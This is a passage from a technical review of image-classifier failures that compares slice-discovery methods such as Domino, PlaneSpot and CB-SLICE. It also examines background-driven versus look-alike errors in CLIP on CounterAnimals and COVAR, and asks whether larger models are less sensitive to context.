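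A third check needs no new photos. The researcher could raise ResNet-50's logit for "desktop computer" by a constant, chosen so that ResNet-50 gives that answer as often as VOLO does over the whole validation set, and then compare the two models again on the cluttered photos. If VOLO's advantage disappears, a general preference for the label would explain the advantage.

The map may also favour the stronger model, because the links in each comparison came only from that model's embeddings. In the comparison between VOLO and ResNet-50, VOLO's embeddings determined which photos counted as neighbours. VOLO's predictions for neighbouring photos are therefore likely to be similar, while ResNet-50's may look more scattered. Rebuilding the map with ResNet-50's embeddings, or with those of an unrelated encoder, would show whether the same groups appear.

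Finally, the three classes are examples chosen from 1,000. Liu and colleagues do not count how often the stronger model was less distracted or more distracted, so these cases can't support a general claim about stronger models.

### How often discovery methods find known subgroups

A discovery method can return convincing groups on any dataset, so researchers test it on subgroups they already know. Liu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on seven photos of cars mislabelled "cassette player", which their map had revealed in the ten-class part of ImageNet. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 a hundred times and rebuilt the map each time. In 74 of the maps, all seven photos appeared close together, next to images of another class, and at least four did in each of the other maps.

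On average, the retrained models misclassified only 1.3 of the seven photos because they had learned to repeat the wrong label, so a list of errors would have missed most of the photos. The test shows that GTDA can reliably find one known group, but it didn't measure how many other groups the method misses.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a much larger test for their own method, Domino. It uses CLIP to embed the images and fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that the images come from several overlapping clusters. The likelihood of one image is

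$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is cluster $j$, $z$ is the image's embedding, $y$ is its label and $\hat y$ is the classifier's prediction. A larger $\gamma$ makes the clusters depend more on the type of error and less on what the images look like. Because CLIP also embeds text, Domino can then search a list of phrases for the one that best describes each cluster.

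The test had 1,235 settings, each with a real or simulated classifier that does badly on a known subgroup. The subgroup was either rare in training, affected by wrong labels, or created by a correlation between the class and something else, as with birds and sky. The settings included photos, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the known subgroup in 36% of settings, and no earlier method found it in more than 23%. For the photos, Domino's top-ranked phrase named the subgroup correctly in 35–41% of settings, depending on the type of subgroup.

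The subgroups created by a correlation are the closest to context errors, and on these the much simpler method of sorting images into the cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino's mixture model. This probably worked because a classifier that relies on the sky will predict birds in empty skies, so its false positives already form the subgroup. The cell for photos labelled "hook" that ResNet-50 classified as "chain" should likewise reveal the chain problem without a map. GTDA is likely to add more for the partly visible hooks, if the wrong predictions for those are spread over many classes.

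Another of their results is relevant to GTDA, which uses a classifier's own embeddings. When the researchers gave Domino's mixture model the tested classifier's embeddings instead of CLIP's, its precision on photos fell by nearly 15 points, but much less for correlations. A classifier that relies on a companion object has to represent that object, so its embeddings contain the necessary information.

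Success rates also depend on how artificial the images are. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) created weaknesses in classifiers by mislabelling chosen subgroups of the training images. The images were either simple drawings of coloured shapes or COCO photos. The table shows the average share of these subgroups that each method found.

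| Method | Drawings | COCO photos |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, reduces the classifier's embeddings to two dimensions before clustering them. Even this method missed about half of the subgroups in photos, although the researchers had lowered the threshold for success there. A subgroup in the photos counted as found if the returned groups contained at least 50% of its images, compared with 80% for the drawings.

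All four methods did worse when a classifier had several weaknesses, and often merged different weaknesses into one group. They were also worse at finding specific combinations, such as elephants with people, than whole classes, such as zebras, so unusual pairs of objects are among the harder subgroups to discover.

The newest methods have higher reported rates. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that first predicts properties, such as "lake background" or "medium size", and then chooses the class from those properties alone. It clusters the classifier's errors by the properties that most affected the answer.

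They tested it on Waterbirds, where the difficult subgroups are birds on mismatched backgrounds, and on MetaShift, where they are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. For each known subgroup, they took the discovered group that matched it best. The table shows what share of the discovered group's ten most typical images belong to the known subgroup (*precision at 10*), then what share of all the discovered group's images do. All the methods analysed the same kind of concept bottleneck model.

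| Method | Waterbirds: top ten | Waterbirds: whole group | MetaShift: top ten | MetaShift: whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0% | 4% | 13% | 11% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 18% | 8% | 84% | 72% |
| Domino | 62% | 24% | 86% | 40% |
| CB-SLICE | 83% | 76% | 91% | 86% |

Precision at 10 can make a group look much purer than it is. On MetaShift, 86% of Domino's ten most typical images came from the right subgroup, but 60% of the whole group did not, so accuracy measured on the group would mostly reflect images from outside that subgroup. The researchers also used the true subgroups to choose the best match, which someone with an unannotated dataset could not do.

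The comparison also favours CB-SLICE because its list of properties included the backgrounds that define the difficult subgroups. Someone had to suspect that backgrounds mattered and annotate them beforehand. The method can only show which of the listed properties matter, so it can't discover a companion object that is missing from the list.

The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, so the background alone usually didn't cause an error. In one group of errors, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for land birds. In the data, 94% of medium-sized birds were water birds, as were all medium-sized birds by a lake. The bird's apparent size and its background together led the model to predict the wrong class.

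Other recent methods start from possible explanations instead of clusters. *LADDER* (2024) uses a language model to reason about a classifier's errors and suggest causes. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also generates descriptions, such as "bicycle at night", and then tests them. A vision–language model scores how well each object fits a description, and the method keeps the description if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

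The standard version of that test uses the steepest increase found in any of many small sets of objects, some perhaps with as few as five, and chance alone can produce a steep increase in one of them. The researchers also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation.

Their benchmark is useful for distinguishing context from resemblance because its 42 expert-defined subgroups include both "contextual interference" and "semantic confusion". For detection, precision at 10 was 73%, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. But the benchmark covers detectors and a segmentation model, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers. It is also easier than real use, because the researchers replaced all predictions outside the chosen subgroups with correct ones.

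None of these comparisons includes GTDA, so they can't show whether its maps would find more or fewer known subgroups than the other methods.

### Measuring accuracy on different photos

A method that searches for errors can greatly understate a classifier's accuracy on a subgroup. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on photos of zebras with people. If a discovery method returns only the 10% that the classifier got wrong, the group is correctly described as zebras with people, but its accuracy is 0%, which is 90 points too low. CB-SLICE groups only misclassified images, so accuracy within its groups is always zero and can't be used to estimate accuracy on the whole subgroup.

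Even if the method ignores errors, the worst of many groups will look worse than it is by chance, as with worst-group accuracy. Eyuboglu and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting the clusters on one set of images and applying them to another. GTDA's ImageNet maps lack this separation. Only 50,000 of the 1.33 million images (3.8%) come from the validation set, and groups average about 20 images, so a typical group contains less than one validation image. Differences between the models within a group mostly come from photos they were trained on, and may partly reflect how well each model memorised them.

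Even when a group is confirmed on new images, someone still has to describe what its images share, and that description can be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer science students and a ResNet-18 trained on COCO. The students looked at groups of 20 photos and wrote where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then used CLIP to find photos that fitted each description, whether or not the model had classified them correctly, and checked the matches by hand. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 points below its average for the class.

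By that standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. Some descriptions had as few as 15 matching photos, which gives a margin of error of about 27 points, so individual verdicts are uncertain.

Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, it was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all groups from the two methods. The three students who saw each group all agreed on its description in only a quarter of cases, including a group that showed broccoli on pizza.

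To turn the "hook" result into a measurement, a researcher would first write a rule, such as "a hook with a chain visible", and then collect new photos that fit it without looking at any model's predictions. The comparison group should be photos of hooks without chains. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a study of medical images, similarly defines an error attribute by comparing error rates with and without the attribute within one class.

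ImageNet's validation set is too small for this test. It has only 50 photos of hooks, so if a fifth of them included a chain, each of those 10 photos would change the subgroup's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

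## Separating errors caused by surroundings from errors caused by similar classes

Lower accuracy in unusual surroundings doesn't prove that the surroundings caused the errors, because the animals may also look different there. A ptarmigan is a northern grouse that is white in winter and mottled brown in summer. Suppose a classifier recognises ptarmigans on snow but labels many of those on grass "prairie chicken", another kind of grouse. The grass may have caused these errors, but so may the birds' plumage. Most ptarmigans on grass are in summer plumage, which makes them look more like prairie chickens, so the classifier might make the same errors with no background at all. An animal's pose and its size in the picture can also differ from place to place.

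Researchers disagree about how far this problem affects CounterAnimals, a set of natural photos meant to show how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

### How CounterAnimals sorts its photos

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the dataset in four steps:

1. They took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photos of each animal from iNaturalist.
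2. They removed photos that were mislabelled, damaged or showed more than one class, and photos in which the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the picture.
3. They gave each photo one of 14 background labels, such as snow, grass, water or tree.
4. They tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the LAION collection. They kept a class if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the *common* (or easy) group, and the one with the lowest became the *counter* (or hard) group.

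The result is 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photos of 45 kinds of animal. The table shows the accuracy of the model from step 4 on five of those kinds.

| Animal | Common group | Accuracy | Counter group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
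| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Over the whole dataset, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%.

Sorting photos into groups by a model's results guarantees an accuracy gap between the groups for that model. If a model were 70% accurate on every background, and step 4 compared four backgrounds with 100 photos each, the best and worst would still differ by about 9 points on average by chance. The actual gap of 30 points is much too large to be chance alone, but any consistent difference between the photos could have caused it. The procedure also defines the common group as the one on which this model did best, without counting how often an animal appears on each background.

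### The case for blaming the background

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies on backgrounds. Step 2 supports this by removing photos in which the animal is small or hidden, which makes it less likely that the counter photos are harder because the animals are difficult to see.

The gap also appeared in other CLIP models, so it is not specific to the model used to sort the photos. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, trained on the same pictures as the original model, lost more than 17 points, and ViT-B/32 models trained on other collections lost about 24 points. But all the models classified the same photos, so they would all do worse on the counter group if its animals were harder to identify.

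Classifiers trained only on ImageNet provide a better control. If the counter photos were simply harder, these classifiers should lose about as much accuracy as CLIP models. They lost 8 to 20 points, less than CLIP models with the same architecture. For example, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points, while CLIP models using ViT-B/16 lost 14.4 to 20.9.

The ImageNet network may do better in this comparison because its training taught it to distinguish exactly these classes, which would help it with look-alike animals. One of the CLIP models helps to test this explanation, because it matched the ImageNet network on the common group, at 85.0%. It still lost 4.4 points more on the counter group. This is evidence that the background contributes to CLIP's errors, but much less than the original 30-point gap suggests. The ImageNet network probably uses backgrounds too, so the 4.4 points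 don't measure CLIP's total reliance on them.

Wang and colleagues also analyse a simplified CLIP whose images have one feature from the object and one from the background. They prove that it will often fail on mismatched backgrounds if the background feature is strong and nearly always matches the object in training. In a related experiment, they put objects from nine classes on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of each class's training images sharing one background colour. When the colours changed, CLIP fine-tuned with its usual objective did no better than a network trained on labels, even if the captions had named the background colour.

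The proof and the experiment show that CLIP's training method doesn't prevent reliance on backgrounds, but they don't show how much of the drop on CounterAnimals comes from that reliance. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that alter a model's internal representations, still describes the drop as a sign that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

### Taking the background away

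If backgrounds cause the whole drop, removing them should close the gap between the two groups. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). A segmentation program outlined the objects in each photo. For each outline, the researchers painted everything outside it grey, cropped the picture to a square around the object and enlarged it to the normal input size. They then kept the version for which CLIP's probability for the correct label was highest.

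| CLIP model | Gap with whole photos | Gap with background removed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's training data | 15.0 points | 8.5 points |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp training data | about 10 points | about 10 points |
| ViT-H/14, DFN training data | about 6 points | about 6 points |

For two of these models, removing the background barely changed the gap. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the counter photos are also harder for other reasons, which may account for a gap of 8 to 10 points. A flying flamingo, for example, has a different outline from one standing in water. The result for OpenAI's model fits the background explanation better, because removing the background cut its 15-point gap by 6.5 points.

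Using the correct label to choose an outline could undermine the test by selecting, for example, a patch of water because water suggests "flamingo". This happened in only 5 of the 100 Waterbirds photos that the researchers checked. When they chose outlines by how certain several CLIP models were, without using the label, the gap for OpenAI's model was 8.8 points, almost the same as before.

Cropping is a more serious problem because it enlarges the animal. If animals in the counter group tend to be smaller, enlargement would help them more and narrow the gap even if backgrounds had no effect. Bad outlines could widen the gap if they are more common in the counter group. A useful control would crop and enlarge each photo in the same way but leave the original background visible inside the square. The difference between this version and the grey one would show the effect of removing the remaining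 background.

The researchers also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as an extra input alongside the full photo. Its gap narrowed only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. Using the full photo avoids the effects of cropping, but AlphaCLIP could still have used the background.

### Finding the regions that support an answer

Another approach is to leave the photo intact and find out which parts of it led to CLIP's answer. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, developed a method for this called *cluster-based concept importance* (CCI). For a ViT-B/16, it works as follows:

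1. Take the embeddings of the image's 196 patches and sort them into seven clusters of similar patches. One cluster might cover a bird and another the water around it.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $s$ between the whole image's embedding and the text embedding of the class that CLIP predicted.
3. Stop the network from using the patches in cluster $k$, by setting their attention weights to zero, and compute the new similarity $s_k$.
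4. Repeat step 3 for every cluster, and divide each drop in similarity by the sum of all the drops:

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

5. Colour each patch by the weight of its cluster to produce a map.

Suppose CLIP correctly labels a photo "water ouzel", a bird that lives by streams, with a similarity of 0.30. For simplicity, the photo has only three clusters. Blocking the water lowers the similarity to 0.24, blocking the bird lowers it to 0.27 and blocking the rocks lowers it to 0.29. The drops are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, so the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. The label is right, but most of its support comes from the water. Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern in a real photo of a water ouzel, which would count as a success if only accuracy were measured.

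One test of the maps replaced the highest-rated pixels with noise in small steps and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Averaged over the steps, ImageNet accuracy was 18% with CCI and 25% with the next best method, so CCI was better at finding the regions that CLIP needed. The test doesn't show whether CCI correctly sorts errors by cause.

To sort the errors, the researchers used a segmentation program called GroundedSAM to separate each photo into foreground and background. They called an error *background-driven* or *foreground-driven* according to which part the map overlapped more. For foreground-driven errors, they gave GPT-4o the names of the true and predicted classes and asked whether the two look alike. If the response was "similar", they counted the error as a fine-grained confusion.

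### Shares of errors and shares of photos

CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common photos and 46.6% of the counter photos. Agarwal and colleagues report that 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, were caused by the background. They argue that the model relies on backgrounds almost equally in both groups, so accuracy is a poor measure of that reliance.

The two small percentages are shares of errors, not of photos. On a poster about the study, Agarwal and colleagues describe background-driven errors as a small fraction of "overall prediction failures". Their results on another dataset confirm this. One model misclassified 34.8% of the images, but its background-driven and fine-grained percentages add up to 70.3%, so they can't be shares of all images.

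Converting the percentages changes the comparison between the groups:

| Group | Errors, share of photos | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 32.1% | 6.23% | 2.0% |
| Counter | 46.6% | 7.26% | 3.4% |

CLIP's background-driven errors were therefore about 70% more frequent in the counter group, but they account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 extra errors per 100 photos. If the sorting is accurate, Agarwal and colleagues are right that most of the drop in accuracy has other causes.

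Fine-grained confusions made up 60.4% of errors on CounterAnimals, with both groups combined, and 46.6% on ImageNet. In a workshop version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues define these percentages as shares of foreground-driven errors only, which would correspond to about 56% of all errors on CounterAnimals and 42% on ImageNet. Fine-grained confusions are the largest category on CounterAnimals under either definition.

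### COVAR: the same object in many places

CounterAnimals compares different animals on different backgrounds, whereas COVAR (Controlled Variants), built by Agarwal and colleagues, keeps the object and changes the background. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 classes, including zebras, dishwashers and submarines. They used the image-editing model Emu2 to put every object on 20 backgrounds, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track, which produced 33,000 images.

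The researchers made 11 further versions of each image: four with a smaller object, two from new viewpoints, two mirrored or upside down, one shifted, one cropped and one rotated. Including the originals, COVAR has 12 × 33,000 = 396,000 images.

CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the 33,000 images with new backgrounds than on the original photos. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. Differences in pose can't explain the drop, because the same photographed object appears on all 20 backgrounds.

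Editing might explain some of the errors. In one study, 41 people rated how well the editing preserved the object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5, but changes that people overlook can still affect a network. Comparing usual and unusual backgrounds within COVAR would be fairer, because Emu2 generated all of them.

The next table gives CLIP ViT-B/16's errors on four parts of COVAR. The three lower rows also have the new backgrounds.

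| Version | Errors, share of images | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Upside down | 64.8% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| New viewpoint | 73.9% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Smaller object | 75.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Shrinking the object had by far the largest effect. For example, CLIP correctly labelled an elephant on a railway track but labelled a smaller version of the same elephant "freight car". Agarwal and colleagues conclude that new viewpoints lower accuracy without increasing reliance on backgrounds, because the share of errors caused by backgrounds hardly changes. As a share of all images, however, these errors rose from 7.5% to 12.4%.

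CLIP makes more background-driven errors on small objects, but this doesn't necessarily mean it weighs evidence badly. The researchers made objects smaller by enlarging the canvas by a factor of up to eight and having an image generator fill in the new area. If that factor applies to the width, an object that originally filled the picture would be only 28 pixels wide in the model's input, less than the width of two ViT-B/16 patches. When an object is that unclear, a classifier should give the surroundings more weight, even though they are misleading in these images.

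### When the object supports the answer but the context decides it

CCI identifies the regions that support the predicted class. It doesn't identify what made that class beat the correct one. Suppose a malamute is standing in snow, and the dog and the snow each contribute separately to the logits:

| Source | Malamute | Husky | Husky's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
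| Total | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 |

The classifier predicts "husky". The dog contributes 3.8 of husky's 4.3 points, or 88%, so the map would be centred on the dog. GPT-4o would probably attribute the error to the similarity between the two breeds, and the error would count as a fine-grained confusion. But without the snow, the classifier would have predicted "malamute". A map of the *difference* between the two logits would show this, because only the snow adds more to husky's logit than to malamute's.

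*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) suggests that treating the contributions as a sum is a reasonable simplification for CLIP. Zaazou and Thomas pasted COCO objects onto photos of places to make 300,000 scenes, then compared each scene's embedding with the sum of the object's and the place's embeddings. The cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP2, compared with 0.72 for a network trained on ImageNet labels. These figures may somewhat overstate the fit, because CLIP's embeddings of natural images all point in roughly similar directions.

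Zaazou and Thomas also provide evidence that surroundings affect choices between similar animals. They used two pairs of birds from CounterAnimals that share outlines and camouflage: brambling and bulbul, and ptarmigan and prairie chicken. Their training method pastes a cut-out object onto many random backgrounds, averages the embeddings, and trains the encoder to produce that average whatever the background.

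For brambling and bulbul, this raised SigLIP2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, from 36.3% to 56.7%. Guessing between the two birds would score 50%. In tests with a trained classifier on top, the method also beat an encoder that had learned from the same pasted images with ordinary labels. This supports the idea that some of the gain came from suppressing the background, not just from training on more birds.

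The labels that Agarwal and colleagues gave to the errors have other weaknesses:

- **Context objects count as foreground.** The researchers told GroundedSAM to include all foreground objects. When CLIP labelled a polar bear "bucket" because of a bucket in the photo, the error was therefore foreground-driven. Between 33% and 37% of the errors on CounterAnimals were foreground-driven but not fine-grained, and some of these may come from context objects. Their number is probably limited, because Wang and colleagues removed photos showing more than one class.
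- **GPT-4o sees only names.** The prompt asks about appearance and gives siamang and chimpanzee as an example of a similar pair. But GPT-4o can't tell whether the animal in a particular photo looks like the predicted class. A white ptarmigan looks less like a prairie chicken than a brown one does, yet both would get the same verdict.
- **The maps may miss some of the background's influence.** The main paper describes blocking a cluster in every layer of the network, while the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking it only in the last. By the last layer, information about the water may already have spread to the bird's patches, where blocking the water can't remove it.

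The supplement also reports a test on misclassified images from Waterbirds, a dataset designed so that mismatched backgrounds cause errors. CCI gave the background a mean score of 0.16, which the researchers present as a success because another method gave it 0.04. If the scores are shares of the total, however, CCI would label many of these errors as caused by the foreground.

These weaknesses mostly cause context errors to be undercounted. The 6.7% of CounterAnimals errors labelled background-driven is therefore better read as the share in which the background dominated the answer than as the share that changing the background would correct.

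### Varying the surroundings and the look-alike together

Waterbirds has part of the design needed to separate the two causes, because it shows both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 90.5% on water and 99.1% on land. CLIP was less accurate on each kind of bird when the bird appeared on the other kind's background. A background that was simply harder would have lowered accuracy for both kinds, so the mismatch matters.

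Waterbirds doesn't show how similar classes contribute. To find out, a researcher could also vary whether a look-alike is available as an answer. For the ptarmigan, the test would have these steps:

1. Ask people which other class looks most like a ptarmigan. The tested model's own confusions are unsuitable for this, because surroundings may have caused them.
2. Cut out a set of ptarmigans and paste each one onto both snow and grass, at the same size and position.
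3. Record the model's answers with all classes available.
4. Delete the score for "prairie chicken" and record the highest-scoring class that remains. This requires no retraining.

The table shows invented accuracies for two models.

| Background | A, without prairie chicken | A, with prairie chicken | B, without prairie chicken | B, with prairie chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 95% | 90% | 95% | 80% |
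| Grass | 90% | 60% | 85% | 70% |

For model B, the two causes of error are separate. Grass lowers accuracy by 10 points whether or not the look-alike is available, and the look-alike lowers it by 15 points on either background.

For model A, grass lowers accuracy by 5 points without the look-alike and by 30 points with it. The difference is the *interaction*:

$$(90-60)-(95-90)=25 \text{ points}$$

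Accuracy falls by 35 points, from 95% to 60%. Grass alone accounts for 5 points and the look-alike alone for another 5. The other 25 points are lost only when both are present, so they can't be assigned to either cause alone.

A comparison like the one in CounterAnimals uses only the columns with all classes available, so it would attribute model A's whole drop from 90% to 60% to the background. CCI might label most of the same errors fine-grained confusions, because most of the support for "prairie chicken" comes from the bird itself. The two methods could therefore disagree about the cause even if both measured correctly.

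Surroundings and similar classes can interact in their effect on accuracy without any special mechanism inside the network. Suppose that, for a photo of a ptarmigan, the ptarmigan logit is 0.5 above prairie chicken and 3 above every other class, and that grass reduces both leads by 1. The classifier then answers "prairie chicken" if that class is available and "ptarmigan" if it isn't. The researcher should therefore report the changes in logits as well as the four accuracies.

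The test also needs enough images. With 200 independent images for each of model A's four accuracies, the 95% margin of error on the interaction would be about 9.5 points. With 50 images for each, it would be about 19 points, nearly as large as the effect. Using the same birds in all four conditions would usually reduce the margin.

The researcher should report results for white and brown ptarmigans separately. Cut-outs make it possible to put brown birds on snow and white birds on grass, combinations that are rare in natural photos. If the classifier often misidentifies brown birds on both backgrounds, plumage is the main problem. If it does so only on grass, the brown birds' resemblance to prairie chickens matters mainly when the background is also typical of prairie chickens.

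## Whether stronger models are less sensitive

VOLO's predictions on cluttered photos of desktop computers were steadier than ResNet-50's, but this comparison covers only one class out of 1,000. Whether stronger models are less sensitive in general depends on how researchers define "stronger" and measure sensitivity, and the published comparisons differ on both.

### What makes a model stronger

*Model strength* is a loose term for several properties that often increase together:

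- **Overall accuracy** is the score on an ordinary test set.
- **Size** is the number of weights, also called parameters. In the names of Vision Transformers, S, B, L, H and bigG stand for increasingly large networks.
- **The amount of training data** can vary a thousandfold. The original ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images, while LAION-2B has about two billion captioned pictures.
- **The quality of training data** depends on how its builders chose it. DataComp-1B is a smaller collection than LAION-2B, but more carefully selected.
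- **Input detail** depends on image resolution and patch size.

A square image gives a Vision Transformer

$$N=\left(\frac{\text{image width}}{\text{patch width}}\right)^2$$

patches. With images 224 pixels wide, ViT-B/32 has 49 patches, a quarter as many as ViT-B/16. At 384 pixels, ViT-B/16 has 576. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of weights, so a comparison between them tests the effect of detail, not size. A comparison between ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 changes both.

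Accuracy results from training, while developers choose the other four properties. A more accurate model's advantage may come from any of those four, or from a better training method.

### Absolute gaps and error ratios

A stronger model can be less sensitive by the accuracy gap between typical and atypical images but more sensitive by the ratio of its error rates. Suppose a model classifies 90% of typical images and 80% of atypical ones correctly, and its successor classifies 96% and 91% correctly. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5, but the ratio of the error rate on atypical images to the rate on typical ones rises from 2.0 (20% against 10%) to 2.25 (9% against 4%).

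If $e$ is the error rate on typical images and $r$ is the ratio of the two error rates, then

$$\text{gap}=(r-1)\,e$$

Halving a model's error rates on both typical and atypical images halves the accuracy gap between them, even though unusual context objects still multiply the errors by the same factor. High accuracy also limits the size of the gap. A model that gets 96% of atypical images right can't have a gap of more than 4 points.

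Weak models can have small gaps too, because they do badly on both typical and atypical images. The table adds an invented weak model and a third measure, the *odds ratio*. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the odds ratio compares these odds for typical and atypical images.

| Model | Typical | Atypical | Gap | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
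|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 25% | 5 | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| Older | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Newer | 96% | 91% | 5 | 2.25 | 2.37 |

As accuracy rises, the gap here grows and then shrinks, while both ratios keep rising. The gap is the right measure for estimating how many extra dogs an app will misidentify in unusual places. An error ratio better shows whether progress on atypical images has kept pace with progress on typical ones. Most of the studies below report only gaps, and some don't give the scores needed to calculate a ratio.

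### The early evidence from ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues asked in 2020 whether progress on ImageNet had come from better use of backgrounds. They found that more accurate networks were better at identifying an object's class from the background alone, but were also less affected by misleading backgrounds. The table shows their results for five networks trained on ImageNet. The gap is how much accuracy drops when an object is pasted onto a background from a random class instead of its own class. The last column is calculated from the same scores.

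| ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on backgrounds alone | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 13.6 | 1.45 |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 11.9 | 1.59 |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 6.0 | 1.34 |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 8.7 | 1.48 |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 7.8 | 1.53 |

Both kinds of error were roughly half as large for the most accurate network as for the least accurate, and the gap between them fell from 13.6 points to 7.8. The error ratio rose slightly, from 1.45 to 1.53. Five networks are too few to establish a trend in the ratio, but there is no sign in the table that more accurate networks did relatively better on mismatched backgrounds.

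A stronger network can use backgrounds more and still be misled by them less often. Suppose a weak network classifies a photo of a malamute with a misleading background. The dog's own features put the malamute logit 1 point above the husky logit, but the background reduces that lead by 1.5, so the network predicts "husky". In a stronger network, the dog's features give a lead of 4 points and the same background reduces it by 2, so the network predicts "malamute" even though the background has more influence on its logits.

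Newer networks also get a lot of information from backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models on ImageNet images after removing the objects. Some models still ranked the missing object's class among their top five predictions for about 40% of the images. BEiT and ConvNeXt, two model families introduced in the 2020s, scored highest, while CLIP and older convolutional networks scored lower. These scores show how much the models can infer from a background, but not how often a background misleads them.

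### Larger models trained on the same data

Larger models seem to be less sensitive when the training data stay the same. Gairola and colleagues measured this on generated scenes in which a target object appears with either usual or unusual companion objects. The table gives the average gap over scenes with zero to four companions.

| Network | Training data | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 16.5 |
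| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 14.7 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 11.4 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 11.0 |
| DINOv3, ViT-S | 1.7 billion unlabelled images | 28.1 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 1.7 billion unlabelled images | 23.9 |
| DINOv3, ViT-H+ | 1.7 billion unlabelled images | 19.8 |

Within both the OpenCLIP and DINOv3 families, the larger networks have smaller gaps. The gaps aren't comparable between families, because OpenCLIP is scored by mean average precision and a linear probe on DINOv3 is scored by F1.

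Part of OpenCLIP's improvement comes from finer patches. The gap fell by 1.8 points between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which are almost the same size. Most of the remaining drop came between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and moving to ViT-H/14 reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points. If the benefit of size has levelled off at that point, much larger networks of the same kind would still have a gap of about 11 points.

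For DINOv3, the improvement is clearest on scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO, where the F1 score rose from 19.0% for the smallest network to 52.8% for the largest. Some of this gain may come from the linear probes, which have more features to work with because larger networks produce longer embeddings. Even with the largest network, many objects were missed or wrongly reported.

Larger CLIP models are also better at rejecting photos that suggest a class without showing it. For the class "malamute", such a photo might show an empty, snowy slope. Dreyer and colleagues looked for internal features that unexpectedly raised a class's score on photos of something else, and checked them by hand. They found 57 sets of photos with misleading visual associations and added 50 cases that other researchers had already documented.

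They then measured the probability that a random photo of the real class scores higher than a random misleading one. Larger models did consistently better. The larger models were also better at separating the real class from unrelated photos, so their advantage may reflect better recognition in general rather than a special resistance to misleading associations.

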